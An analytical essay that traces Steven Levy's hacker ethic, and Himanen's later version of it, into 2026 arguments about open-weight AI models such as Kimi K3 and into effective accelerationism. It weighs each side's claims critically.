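# The hacker ethic and its echoes in open-model and AI accelerationist positions

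## What the hacker ethic says and where it came from

The hacker ethic is a set of six norms about computers, information and authority that the American journalist Steven Levy drew from interviews with programmers in the early 1980s. A hacker, in Levy's sense, is a programmer devoted to exploring and improving machines, not necessarily someone who breaks into computers. Levy set out the norms in chapter 2 of *Hackers* (1984, reissued 2010). In 2001 the Finnish philosopher Pekka Himanen widened them into an ethic of work and life in general. Echoes of both versions appear in current arguments about artificial intelligence, among people who want AI models that anyone can download, people who want AI built as fast as possible, and researchers who look for flaws in AI systems and publish them.

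### The six norms

Levy's story opens at MIT in the winter of 1958–59, when a first-year student named Peter Samson, wandering around Building 26 at night, found an unguarded room of card-punching machines. The cards were for an IBM 704 upstairs, a computer costing several million dollars that only its operators could touch. Everyone else handed over a stack of punched cards and waited hours or days for the result. Samson and his friends from the Tech Model Railroad Club much preferred the TX-0, which they could sit down at and run themselves.

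Levy drew from this the norm he called the Hands-On Imperative, which held that access to computers, and to anything else that might teach you how the world works, "should be unlimited and total." The students acted on it with some disregard for property. Levy told the German writer Tilman Baumgärtel in *The Five Commandments of Hackerdom* (2014) that they sometimes jimmied locks to get into the computer centers. When the railroad club needed diodes or relays, a few members waited until dark and took them from where MIT kept them. Levy writes that they were scrupulously honest in other matters and did not think of this as stealing, which he calls willful blindness.

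"All information should be free" has a more practical origin. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so its users wrote their own tools and kept them in a drawer by the console for others to use and improve. Someone who cannot see how a program works cannot fix it, and sharing the best version saves others from writing it again. Levy adds an analogy with the computer itself, which stops working if its parts cannot pass data to one another. Hackers thought any system would benefit from the same easy flow of information. This analogy is much weaker than the practical argument because people who hold information, unlike the parts of a computer, often have interests to protect.

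Hackers' mistrust of authority and support for decentralization follow from the same concern. Levy told Baumgärtel that hackers saw authorities as the people who kept secrets and kept others away from computers, and they expected anyone with centralized power to abuse it. IBM, with its white shirts and roped-off machine rooms, was the usual example. In the book, though, Levy justifies decentralization as a means, arguing that an open system is the best way to keep information moving. He does not say what a hacker should want when decentralization and the flow of information conflict.

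Peter Deutsch was twelve when he came to the TX-0, and the hackers accepted him because he could program. People with impressive credentials had to prove themselves at the console like anyone else. The norm that hackers should be judged by their hacking came from this practice. Levy says the hackers were not especially good-hearted and cared mostly about what a person could add to the state of the art. He lists degrees, age, race and position as bogus criteria, but not sex, which Baumgärtel included when he read the norm back to Levy thirty years later.

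The remaining two items are "You can create art and beauty on a computer" and "Computers can change your life for the better." Hackers found beauty in the code. Memory on the TX-0 was tiny, so they competed at "bumming," or shaving instructions off a working program. A favorite target was the routine that converts binary numbers to decimal for printing. A clumsy programmer might need a hundred instructions. The group got it down to about fifty and could get no further until a hacker named Jensen found a way to do without the usual table of powers of ten and posted a forty-six-instruction version on the bulletin board. Bob Wagner tried to use a computer to improve his own work. He spent two or three months writing three thousand lines of code to make an enormously expensive machine imitate a desk calculator, did his numerical analysis homework on it, and got a zero for having used a computer.

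These two are claims about what computers can do, and Levy told Baumgärtel that nobody today would bother to state the one about art. The other four are rules for how people should behave, and later arguments over who may have a technology rely mostly on them.

### How Levy made the list

Levy wrote the list of principles himself. The MIT hackers issued no manifestos, he says in chapter 2, and agreed on their principles silently. He had started out as a music critic and knew nothing about computers in 1981, when a film producer looking for another *Saturday Night Fever* encouraged him to write a magazine article about hackers. An editor then asked for a book. Levy meant to begin it with the Homebrew Computer Club, a group of Californian hobbyists who built their own machines in the 1970s, and learned of the MIT students only because people he interviewed at Stanford kept mentioning them.

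Levy ended up with three generations: the MIT programmers, the Homebrew hardware builders, and the young game programmers who learned on the machines the Homebrew group had built. He told Baumgärtel that they were very different but "implicitly believed a lot of things" in common, so he decided to codify those beliefs. Even the Hands-On Imperative took shape in a car, while he and one of his subjects talked about opening traffic-light boxes and reprogramming the lights. That person was apparently not from the MIT group, since Levy says the conversation made him think back to the MIT programmers. He uses the traffic-light example in chapter 2, in the middle of a description of MIT.

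So Levy, a reporter, inferred the list from many hours of interviews, with very little written material to check it against, and the chapter illustrates it almost entirely with a dozen or so people around one machine. The best evidence that he got it right comes from his subjects. At the first Hackers Conference, in November 1984, the organizers gave everyone a copy of the book. Levy recalls in *“Hackers” and “Information Wants to Be Free”* (2014) that within a few hours he received a year's worth of corrections, along with congratulations on having captured who they were, though these were people who had chosen to attend a conference inspired by the book.

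The historian Thomas Haigh wrote about Levy's book for *Communications of the ACM* in *When hackers were heroes* (2021). He remarks in *Depictions of IT Work* that the list sums up the MIT hackers so well that people often seem to overlook the rest of the book. The later hackers in the book sold what they made, and Levy wrote at length about what commerce did to the joy of hacking and the habit of sharing.

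Levy told Baumgärtel that "hacker" came to mean an intruder after his book appeared, because of the film *WarGames*. He seems to have misremembered, because the film came out in 1983, before the book, and in his own essay the hackers at the 1984 conference are already appalled at journalists for using the word that way. Both meanings were in circulation when the book came out, and they overlapped more than its admirers like to admit. John Draper, one of Levy's hardware hackers, had gone to jail for exploring the telephone system.

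### How "should be free" became "wants to be free"

The most famous sentence associated with the book, "Information wants to be free," is not in it. The line comes from Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and one of the organizers of the conference, who was speaking in a session on the hacker ethic that Levy chaired. The talk had turned to programs that people could copy freely and pay for if they liked them. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, complained that companies sometimes refuse to release a good program they own. Brand answered that information wants to be expensive, because the right information in the right place changes your life, and that it also wants to be free, because the cost of getting it out keeps falling. He later confirmed to Levy that he had been riffing on the book's line "All information should be free." Baumgärtel had the order reversed, supposing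 that Levy took his line from Brand.

Even that version differs slightly from what Brand said. The economist Joshua Gans found the session on video and reported on Digitopoly (2015) that Brand said information "almost wants to be free." Gans thinks the "almost" matters only for the accuracy of the record. The order of the two claims may matter more. In 1984 Brand put "expensive" first, as a summary of Wozniak's point, and "free" second, as the counterweight. By 1987, in his book *The Media Lab*, he had put "free" first, and he kept that order in his talks, according to Long Now's *Info free story*, in which he traces the phrase through its later versions.

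Levy's sentence and Brand's are different kinds of statement. "Should" puts a demand on people, and the demand holds whether copying is cheap or dear. "Wants to" is a figure of speech for a prediction about costs, and a prediction gives nobody a duty. It may be true that files leak, and still be wrong to leak a particular file. The sense of "free" moves as well. Levy's hackers needed to get at information in order to improve things, while Brand was talking about price. (Richard Stallman, who was in the room and soon afterwards founded the Free Software Foundation, has always insisted that his "free" means unrestricted access and has nothing to do with price.)

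If falling costs push information toward being free while its value to the recipient pushes the other way, as the other half of Brand's remark holds, there is no natural end state for campaigners to wait for. Brand wrote in 1987 that the tension "will not go away" and that each round of new devices makes it worse. People who quote only the first half present one side of an unresolved conflict as inevitable. Wozniak's answer that day was closer to a norm, and more usable than either slogan: "Information should be free but your time should not."

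### Gates and the hobbyists

Bill Gates had fallen out with the Homebrew club over roughly this point eight years earlier. In 1975 a company called MITS was selling the Altair 8800, a computer kit, along with a version of the programming language BASIC that Gates and Paul Allen had written for it. MITS charged much less for BASIC to customers who also bought its memory boards, but the boards were unreliable, so many owners bought memory elsewhere and copied BASIC. A paper tape of BASIC disappeared from a MITS demonstration in Palo Alto that June, and fifty copies turned up in a cardboard box at the next Homebrew meeting.

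Gates (1976), in *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, told computer hobbyists that most of them stole their software. Three people had spent most of a year on BASIC and used more than $40,000 worth of computer time. Fewer than one in ten Altair owners had bought it, and royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 for each hour of work. Gates asked, "Who can afford to do professional work for nothing?" He argued that if nobody paid, nobody would put three person-years into writing, debugging and documenting a program, and hobbyists would have nothing good to run on their machines.

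The Homebrew Computer Club (1976) printed Gates's letter in its newsletter and urged members to write to him. On the front page of the same issue, the editor, Robert Reiling, announced a new newsletter on Tiny BASIC, at $3 for three issues, that would help readers "home brew" their own BASIC. This was in effect an answer to Gates, though Reiling didn't call it one. Hobbyists in several countries soon wrote their own versions. Jim Warren, who edited a magazine for them, wrote that July that nobody steals software when it is free or so cheap that paying is easier than copying. Much later, another club member, Lee Felsenstein, argued that the copying had made Gates's fortune. He reasoned that Gates's BASIC became the standard because everybody had it, so a chip maker that needed a BASIC went to Microsoft for a license.

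Tiny BASIC shows that people will write and share a small program for almost no money. Gates had asked about large programs, and there was no good answer to him until open-source software grew, much of which is written by salaried programmers. Felsenstein's point is true of one company, but it is little help to an author whose copied program never becomes a standard. He also doubted Gates's $40,000 figure, with some reason, since Gates and Allen had done much of their early work on a Harvard computer that the Defense Department had paid for. The MIT hackers likewise worked on a $3 million machine that none of them could have bought, and sharing was easy for them partly because someone else covered their largest cost.

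### One ethic or several

Haigh raises a different difficulty, about what hackers were good at. He wrote to fellow historians in *CACM essay about Levy's 1984 book Hackers* (2021) that, to a manager or a professor of software engineering, the hacker "optimizes the wrong thing" by using the fewest instructions or chips without considering the programmer's time or whoever has to maintain the result. Levy unintentionally supplies an example. Samson refused to explain his code, and one of his programs ran to hundreds of instructions with a single comment, RIPJSB, beside the number 1750. Colleagues puzzled over it until someone worked out that Bach had died that year. Mike Willegal, an engineer who spent the 1980s at a minicomputer maker, replied to Haigh that "hack" was never praise there and meant a shortcut that would cause problems later. Haigh grants that the hackers' minimalism sometimes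 worked well. Because Wozniak habitually cut chips, Apple had a whole computer, including its disk drive, that used fewer chips than IBM's graphics card of the same year.

The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman (2012), in *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls*, describes the hacker ethic as shorthand for a mix of aesthetic and pragmatic imperatives. This shorthand obscures differences among hackers by suggesting a single community. An earlier article by Coleman and Alex Golub, "Hacker Practice" (2008), distinguishes at least three moral outlooks among hackers: those of cryptographers who defend privacy, free-software developers, and an underground that enjoys transgression. Hackers in all three groups value freedom but disagree about what it permits. A developer who publishes source code and an intruder who copies someone else's can both appeal to the norm that information should be free.

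Levy could answer that he claimed only some shared beliefs among groups that otherwise differed, but the six norms alone don't distinguish the developer from the intruder. When Baumgärtel asked him about the activist collective Anonymous, Levy said that he respected civil disobedience but had no respect for people who steal or vandalize "for the hell of it." That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the six norms. Stallman goes further and treats hacking and ethics as separate. He has written that someone can love hacking and have no ethical commitment to treating other people properly.

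### Himanen's ethic of work

Himanen's *The Hacker Ethic and the Spirit of the Information Age* (2001) has a prologue by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and an epilogue by the sociologist Manuel Castells. Its title adapts that of Max Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). Weber argued that Protestantism taught people to regard work as a duty, whatever the work was, and that capitalism kept this attitude after the religion faded. Himanen thinks the information economy has kept it too. He contrasts it with the attitude of hackers, who in his account work because the problem absorbs them and put up with the dull parts for the sake of the whole. He thinks people in other occupations, such as carpenters, can also be hackers.

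Himanen's dispute with Weber's ethic is largely about time. If time is money, as Benjamin Franklin advised, then every hour needs optimizing. Himanen complains that people have begun to run their leisure the same way, scheduling evenings and children like meetings. Hackers follow their own rhythm, and may program through the night and take the afternoon off. Passion and this freedom to arrange one's time are the first two of his seven values. Social worth and openness make up his ethic of money, in which a hacker wants above all to make something that peers value, and lets them use it. His ethic of the network adds activity, which covers free expression and privacy, and caring, which means concern for other people as an end in itself, including those the network economy leaves behind. The seventh value is creativity.

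Openness is the clearest inheritance from Levy. Mistrust of authority is no longer a separate heading, and caring is new. Levy's hackers believed that computers would improve everyone's life, but this was a hope about the effects of machines and did not oblige hackers to do anything more. Caring is an added obligation, which a hacker could fail to meet while following all of Levy's norms.

Hackers in general may not hold these values, since Himanen argues from admirable cases such as Torvalds, Wozniak and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Caring in particular reads more like a recommendation than a finding. The freedom he describes also requires money. Torvalds says as much in the prologue, where he sorts human motives into survival, social life and entertainment and defines a hacker as someone who no longer uses the computer merely to survive. Himanen describes hackers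 who work at an ordinary company for a few years, collect their stock options, and only then work as they please. A cleaner on a fixed shift cannot adopt this ethic just by thinking differently about work. An employer may welcome a programmer who works through the night out of passion, but Himanen gives that programmer little help in telling the new work ethic from the old one.

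## The case for downloadable models, and whether they spread power

The TX-0 hackers wanted to use the computer directly. The nearest equivalent with an AI model is to have its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but a closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed partner. Its users send in requests and wait for answers, much as most people at MIT handed their punch cards to the operator of an IBM computer.

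In July 2026 this difference became a political issue in the United States. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3 model and promised to release the weights. In *Kimi K3*, the page describing the model, Moonshot AI reported benchmark results close to those of the best American models of the time. The model scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but was about ten points behind Claude on a very hard general exam.

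Within days, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that officials were again considering a ban, and that it might be nearly impossible to enforce on files anyone can download. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026), citing Axios, described milder options such as procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings. White House officials also accused Moonshot of stealing the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, according to *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (AFP in Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

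### The July 2026 letter

On July 24 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with organizing the letter and counts 235 signatories by August 2. Microsoft's later copy (2026) lists 273. OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined by then, but Anthropic had not. Signing required little, since the letter's requests are addressed to policymakers and no signatory has to release a model.

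The signatories begin with the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who disputed the common belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Software from that movement now supports most of the internet. This is a fair precedent for the claim that giving something away can produce more than selling it, but the history is slightly oversimplified. The leading campaigner in the 1980s, Richard Stallman, spoke of free software and argued from the rights of users. Others introduced the name "open source" in 1998, largely to make the idea more acceptable to business. The letter takes the later view, crediting open source with lower costs and a shared base of knowledge on which American engineers and entrepreneurs could build.

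The argument from access is that a startup, a university or a hospital can build on an advanced model without training one, which very few of them could afford. They can also use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for the most capable models only when a problem needs it. The signatories argue that open weights create competition at several levels, among companies that make models and among those that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Kimi K3 gives this some support. Willison reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), on the day the weights came out, that seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, so having several suppliers did not yet give customers much choice of price.

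I think the argument from control is the strongest in the letter. The provider of a closed model can raise its price, change how it behaves or withdraw it, and the customer can do nothing about it. Someone who has the weights can keep running the same version as long as they have a machine for it. They can also adapt the model to their own work and keep their data on site.

The defense of distillation is bolder. The signatories place it in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, and want narrowly aimed laws against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models." They don't say where learning ends and unlawful extraction begins. The TX-0 hackers chose to share their programs, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI object to this use of their models' outputs. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi (2026) writes that if the accusations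 are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp." Gates made the same complaint in 1976, over much smaller sums. Artzi adds that some people doubt the recent accusations, because of the timeline and because distillation may not work well enough to explain the results.

The letter echoes several of Levy's norms. The Hands-On Imperative covers downloading, inspecting and modifying a model, and the warning that a few closed models would be "single points of failure" reflects both mistrust of authority and support for decentralization. (The signatories also claim that openness makes AI more secure, while Anthropic warns of misuse by attackers and authoritarian governments.) But the letter's purpose is different, because it is about how America "wins the AI era," while the hackers' argument for sharing had nothing to do with national borders. Lichtenberg (2026)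 points out in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Xi Jinping had made a rival claim a week earlier in Shanghai, presenting China as the champion of openness in AI.

Many of the signatories also stand to gain. Artzi observes that Nvidia does well when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. He is just as frank that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that academics like him need open models for their research. He also works for Google DeepMind, but leaves Google out of the discussion. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they help explain why a letter that borrows so much from the hackers is mostly about customers.

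### Two other routes to the same position

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), published in the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI assistant to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company that runs it can read her questions, a government can ask the company for records, and spies or rogue employees can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, since closed models generally require a card from a trusted bank. She would have none of these problems with a model on her own laptop.

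Gladstein's argument is much closer to Levy than the letter is. The authority he mistrusts can imprison an activist, and she benefits even if nobody's economy grows. His evidence is his experience training activists, who have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down. His argument depends on activists running models locally, but he does not say how many of these projects did.

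Meta came to open models through corporate strategy. When the company, then called Facebook, filed to sell shares in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to investors about its "Hacker Way," which meant building things quickly, trying them out and settling arguments with working code. This keeps the hacker ethic's hands-on spirit and its practice of judging people by skill, but decentralization is harder to find in a company whose founder kept a majority of the shareholder votes.

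In 2024 Zuckerberg argued in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" that Meta's Llama models would follow the path of Linux, the freely shared operating system. He acknowledged that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), describe the release as a calculated move to get outside developers to build on Llama and make it a standard, which would put rivals who charged for access at a disadvantage. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." Meta still signed the 2026 letter. A company that opens its models for strategic reasons can keep later ones closed if its strategy changes, although it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

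### What comes with the weights and what doesn't

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, thinks downloadable AI models don't deserve the reputation their advocates have borrowed from open-source software. In *Open Source* (2026), an interview for the AI Now Institute, she grants that open-source licenses arguably did decentralize power. A programmer with the source code and an ordinary computer had most of what they needed to make a competing version. Making a competing AI model takes huge amounts of data, labor and computing infrastructure, and publishing an existing model's weights supplies none of these. Large companies also keep their distribution networks, economies of scale and power to set the standards that everyone else builds to.

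The signatories of the July letter partly concede that a download is not enough, since they ask policymakers to widen access to computing for startups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets. Artzi similarly argues that open-source software thrives on labor that programmers can donate in their spare time, whereas a data center's electricity has to be paid for.

The contrast with software can be overdone, because corporate money and motives were part of open source long before Llama. In a 2020 survey that Nobel and colleagues cite, nearly half of the open-source contributors who answered were paid by their employers for the work. Google made its phone system, Android, open source and gained customers and app developers without gaining competitors.

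Training data is a clearer difference. Nobel and colleagues argue that openness in software was fairly simple because nearly everything depended on the source code. They count eight components in an AI system, including computing, data, source code and weights, and a developer can open some and close others. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some free-software advocates thought the definition was too weak because it does not require the data itself.

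Most well-known open-weight models don't meet even this standard. Mistral, a French company with a reputation for openness, declined to describe the data behind its 7B model because the field was so competitive. Copyright is another reason not to disclose training data, since authors who find their work in it could sue. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts Kimi K3, lists the size, collection and labeling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed."

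Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can run the model, study how it responds and train it further on their own examples, which is more than most people can do with a compiled program. But they can't check what it learned from, remove a bad source and retrain it, or easily tell whether it does well on a test because the answers were in the data. Open weights therefore give people only part of what the hackers needed to fix a program.

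The Kimi K3 license also falls short of the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A company that sells access to models and whose group takes in more than $20 million in a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially. These are the companies best placed to compete with Moonshot at serving the model. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source."

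### How large a computer Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Moonshot released them in a format called MXFP4, which stores each one in four bits, or half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The true figure is slightly higher because MXFP4 also keeps one shared scaling number for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The files on Hugging Face come to 1.56 terabytes, presumably because Moonshot stores some parts at higher precision. A good laptop has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take more than forty laptops. Nvidia tested the model on eight of its GB300 data-center chips.

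A home computer could in principle get partly round this by keeping the whole model on a large drive and reading in only what it needs. K3 consists largely of 896 blocks called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token, or fragment of a word. Together with the parts it always uses, these come to 104 billion parameters, or about 52 gigabytes. But the next token may need different experts, and a fast drive reads perhaps 7 gigabytes a second, so the owner could wait several seconds for each token.

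A laptop can comfortably run Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. Going by its name, it has about 27 billion parameters, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. In September it became the most-liked model on Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes, perhaps partly because so many people can use it.

So Gladstein's dissident can have privacy or a model near the frontier, but not yet both on her own laptop. If she uses K3 through a hosting company, her questions again go to someone else's server, although she can choose whose. Gladstein partly accepts this. He calls local AI the "holy grail," says it is at an early stage, and concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. A university or a human rights group could buy a server for K3 and let people it trusts use it. That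 would be worthwhile because it would spread power to more institutions, but each user would depend on the institution, as the MIT hackers depended on whoever paid for the TX-0.

### Replies to Whittaker

Whittaker acknowledges that open models have benefits. People can reuse them, adjust them, and run them on their own premises when data has to stay confidential. Signal uses a small one to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them, and the pictures never leave the phone. She disputes the further claim that open models break up the industry's concentration.

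She may underrate how much cheap open models can reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic charge, even if only a handful of companies can train them. Many businesses now prefer Chinese models to stronger but more expensive American ones, which is why the US government became alarmed. This is competition among large firms, but it does help customers. It lasts only as long as someone keeps paying to train models and give them away.

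The publisher Tim O'Reilly agrees that open weights are not enough, and calls them "table stakes." He thinks people are debating the wrong component. In 1995 journalists asked whether Netscape or Microsoft would control the web. Apache, which was open source, won among web servers, but O'Reilly credits its design, a small core to which anyone could add something new without asking. Unix attracted collaborators in the same way under a proprietary license, while OpenOffice, which was open source but built as a single block, never attracted much of a community. He thinks a market stays open when people can easily swap one part for another.

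For AI, that means keeping the model separate from the software around it, which holds the user's instructions, memory and connections to other tools. A user who owns those can change models without starting again. O'Reilly's colleague Addy Osmani says that of the people he works with, almost none tinker with weights, but they constantly rewrite the surrounding software. If that is typical, most hands-on work today is done outside the model, and much of it could be done with a closed one.

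This is a good answer to the fear of being locked in but a weaker answer to Whittaker, because people can only swap models if several companies are making good ones. By contrast, a few programmers could write a web server. O'Reilly points to one possible source of money for open alternatives, Current AI, a public-private partnership that has so far received about $400 million of a $2.5 billion commitment from the French government, technology companies and foundations.

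### Who owns the place where people download

Gladstein prematurely praises Huang for leading Nvidia "to acquire Hugging Face." Huang announced on September 3 that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). As of December 4, the purchase still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

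Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face matters because more than 18 million people use the site to share more than 3 million models. If the deal goes through, the dominant seller of AI chips will also own the main place where people get open models. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. But the US Justice Department is looking into whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt its rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

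Nvidia would still have less power over open models than OpenAI has over ChatGPT. Moonshot also links to Kimi K3 on ModelScope, a Chinese site, and people who have downloaded a model can keep it and, where the license permits, share it. The supply of new models is less secure. Gladstein reports that when Huang left Nvidia's top job on November 12, industry insiders feared American support for open weights might dwindle, and he credits Huang's return with reviving the movement. If the insiders were right to worry, open models depend a good deal on the chief executive of one very large company, which is close to Whittaker's complaint.

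## What effective accelerationism keeps from the hacker ethic and what it drops

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and holds that technology, above all AI, should advance as fast as possible. Its supporters often side with advocates of open-weight models. Marc Andreessen is its best-known supporter, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, signed the July letter. But e/acc grew out of a theory about physics rather than customers' needs.

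Effective accelerationism's main founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on secret projects at Google's research laboratory X and posted on Twitter as Beff Jezos. He and another anonymous writer, bayeslord, developed their ideas in audio conversations at three or four in the morning, with perhaps ten people present. The name made fun of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that AI will cause a catastrophe.

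### The argument from physics

Verdon and bayeslord published the theory in July 2022 as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. Matter continually driven by an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and using up that energy. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.

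The word "exponentially" refers to a theorem of Gavin Crooks. In simplified form,

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the total entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore extremely unlikely to run backwards. This is sound physics, but it compares a process with its own reverse. To compare two different futures, one also has to know how easily matter can get to each of them. Firewood would give off a great deal of heat by burning, and it can still sit in a shed for years.

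Verdon and bayeslord argue that living things copy themselves because more copies use up more free energy, and that intelligence helps living things find resources faster. In their account, people form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete, and a market sends resources to the ones that are useful to civilization. Verdon and bayeslord therefore regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, as the philosopher Nick Land did before them.

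Effective accelerationists argue against slowing down using a result from the biologist Ronald Fisher, that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an industry grows at 2 percent a year and half at 4 percent. The average growth rate is 3 percent, and it rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster firms become a larger share of the industry. If the rates are instead 0 and 6 percent, the average also starts at 3 percent but at first rises nine times as fast. Effective accelerationists argue that regulators slow society's improvement by suppressing variety to make it easier to control. They also argue that regulators work from crude models and poor information, and that anyone who corrupts the top of a hierarchy controls all of it.

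The arithmetic is right, but "fitness" here means only the rate of growth. A firm that grows by dumping waste in a river is fit in this sense, and regulators often want to remove that kind of variety.

### Why growth would be good

Verdon and bayeslord turn this account of what tends to happen into advice when they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe." One reader replied under the post with a story about a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the science, but that is no reason to let her die.

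One answer Verdon gave in a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu was "accelerate or die," since whatever stops adapting gives way to whatever keeps adapting. That gives people who want their family or country to last a reason to accelerate. But the founders also say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate," and Verdon expects that some machines will end up with no tie to humans. He suggests that people could keep up by changing their genes or merging with machines. He says he is at peace with all these outcomes, though someone who wants human beings to survive may not be.

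Verdon also argues that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism will persist, so it is better to measure persistence directly, by the energy a civilization captures. He thinks maximizing pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs. That is a fair objection to making pleasure the goal, but pain can matter in itself even if it evolved as a warning. Verdon compares his critics to people who yelled at Galileo for moving the Earth from the center. But Galileo was correcting a factual mistake about where the Earth is, and measuring energy can't show in the same way that using more of it is good.

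He is also inconsistent about whether the universe needs any help. He told Hsu that nobody can stop progress, but he told one of Hsu's colleagues that governments would have over-regulated AI without his movement. He could reconcile these claims by saying that regulation only delays progress or hands it to someone else, but then he would need another reason to prefer speed to delay.

Andreessen makes an argument for growth that doesn't rely on the physics. He joined the founders for a public discussion in March 2023. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* records it, apparently in notes typed by a listener, so the wording is approximate. Andreessen said that the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, because slow growth deprives people of improvements they would otherwise have had and makes politics a fight over a fixed supply. "Nailed it," Verdon replied. Andreessen expanded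 on this in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October, arguing that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. He also called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism," according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

The argument that delaying AI harms patients is much better. If AI could cure a disease in 2035 and delay pushes the cure to 2040, patients go without it for those five years. But a delay that prevents a disaster saves lives, so the argument depends on how likely a disaster is. Andreessen's manifesto does little to estimate that.

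### What e/acc shares with the hackers

Neither founder claims to be an heir of the hackers. In the *Notes* and the two conversations, they credit physicists, Fisher, Land and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, but mention neither Levy nor his book. When Verdon talks about hacking with Hsu, he means what parasites do to an immune system. Andreessen comes closest to invoking the hackers when he imagines a long contest between companies that lock their models and "misfits and renegades hacking them and opening it back up." The comparison with Levy's norms therefore comes from an outside observer, but it has considerable merit.

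Effective accelerationism keeps the Hands-On Imperative. In the 2023 discussion, just after the weights of Meta's Llama model had leaked, Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit, said "that was amazing, we need more of that." He complained that people had no good large model to tinker with. Bayeslord argued that keeping powerful models on a few companies' servers opens a dangerous gap between those companies and everyone else, while spreading the models gives society a chance to adapt. Verdon now wants a "Second Amendment" for AI computing, so that people can own the machines their AI runs on.

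Mistrust of authority is at least as prominent in e/acc. In 2023, Verdon described the movement as a revolt by talented engineers being crushed by the bureaucracy of big technology companies, and he advised them to quit and build something. He and bayeslord talk about regulators and AI safety advocates much as the MIT students talked about the IBM operators, as people who want to decide what technology everyone else may use.

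Verdon's use of a pseudonym recalls the norm of judging hackers by their hacking. He told Hsu's colleague that he disliked it when people weighed an idea by its author's status and employer, so he published without either until *Forbes* revealed his name in 2023. But he ended up testing how far a post would spread. He says he took an extreme position because Twitter rewarded violent disagreement as well as agreement, and that a hundred short posts a day got far more views than one careful one. When Jensen posted his forty-six-instruction routine, the others could run it and see that it worked, whereas the popularity of a theory of civilization doesn't show whether it is right.

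### Speed without openness

Levy's norms are about what people may do with machines, and the benefits they promise are for people. The TX-0 programmers valued a better computer for what they could do with it. E/acc values the growth of intelligence for its own sake, whatever it runs on. Hsu said that something would have gone very wrong if an ape-like creature with room for ten objects in its working memory still ran things in the far future.

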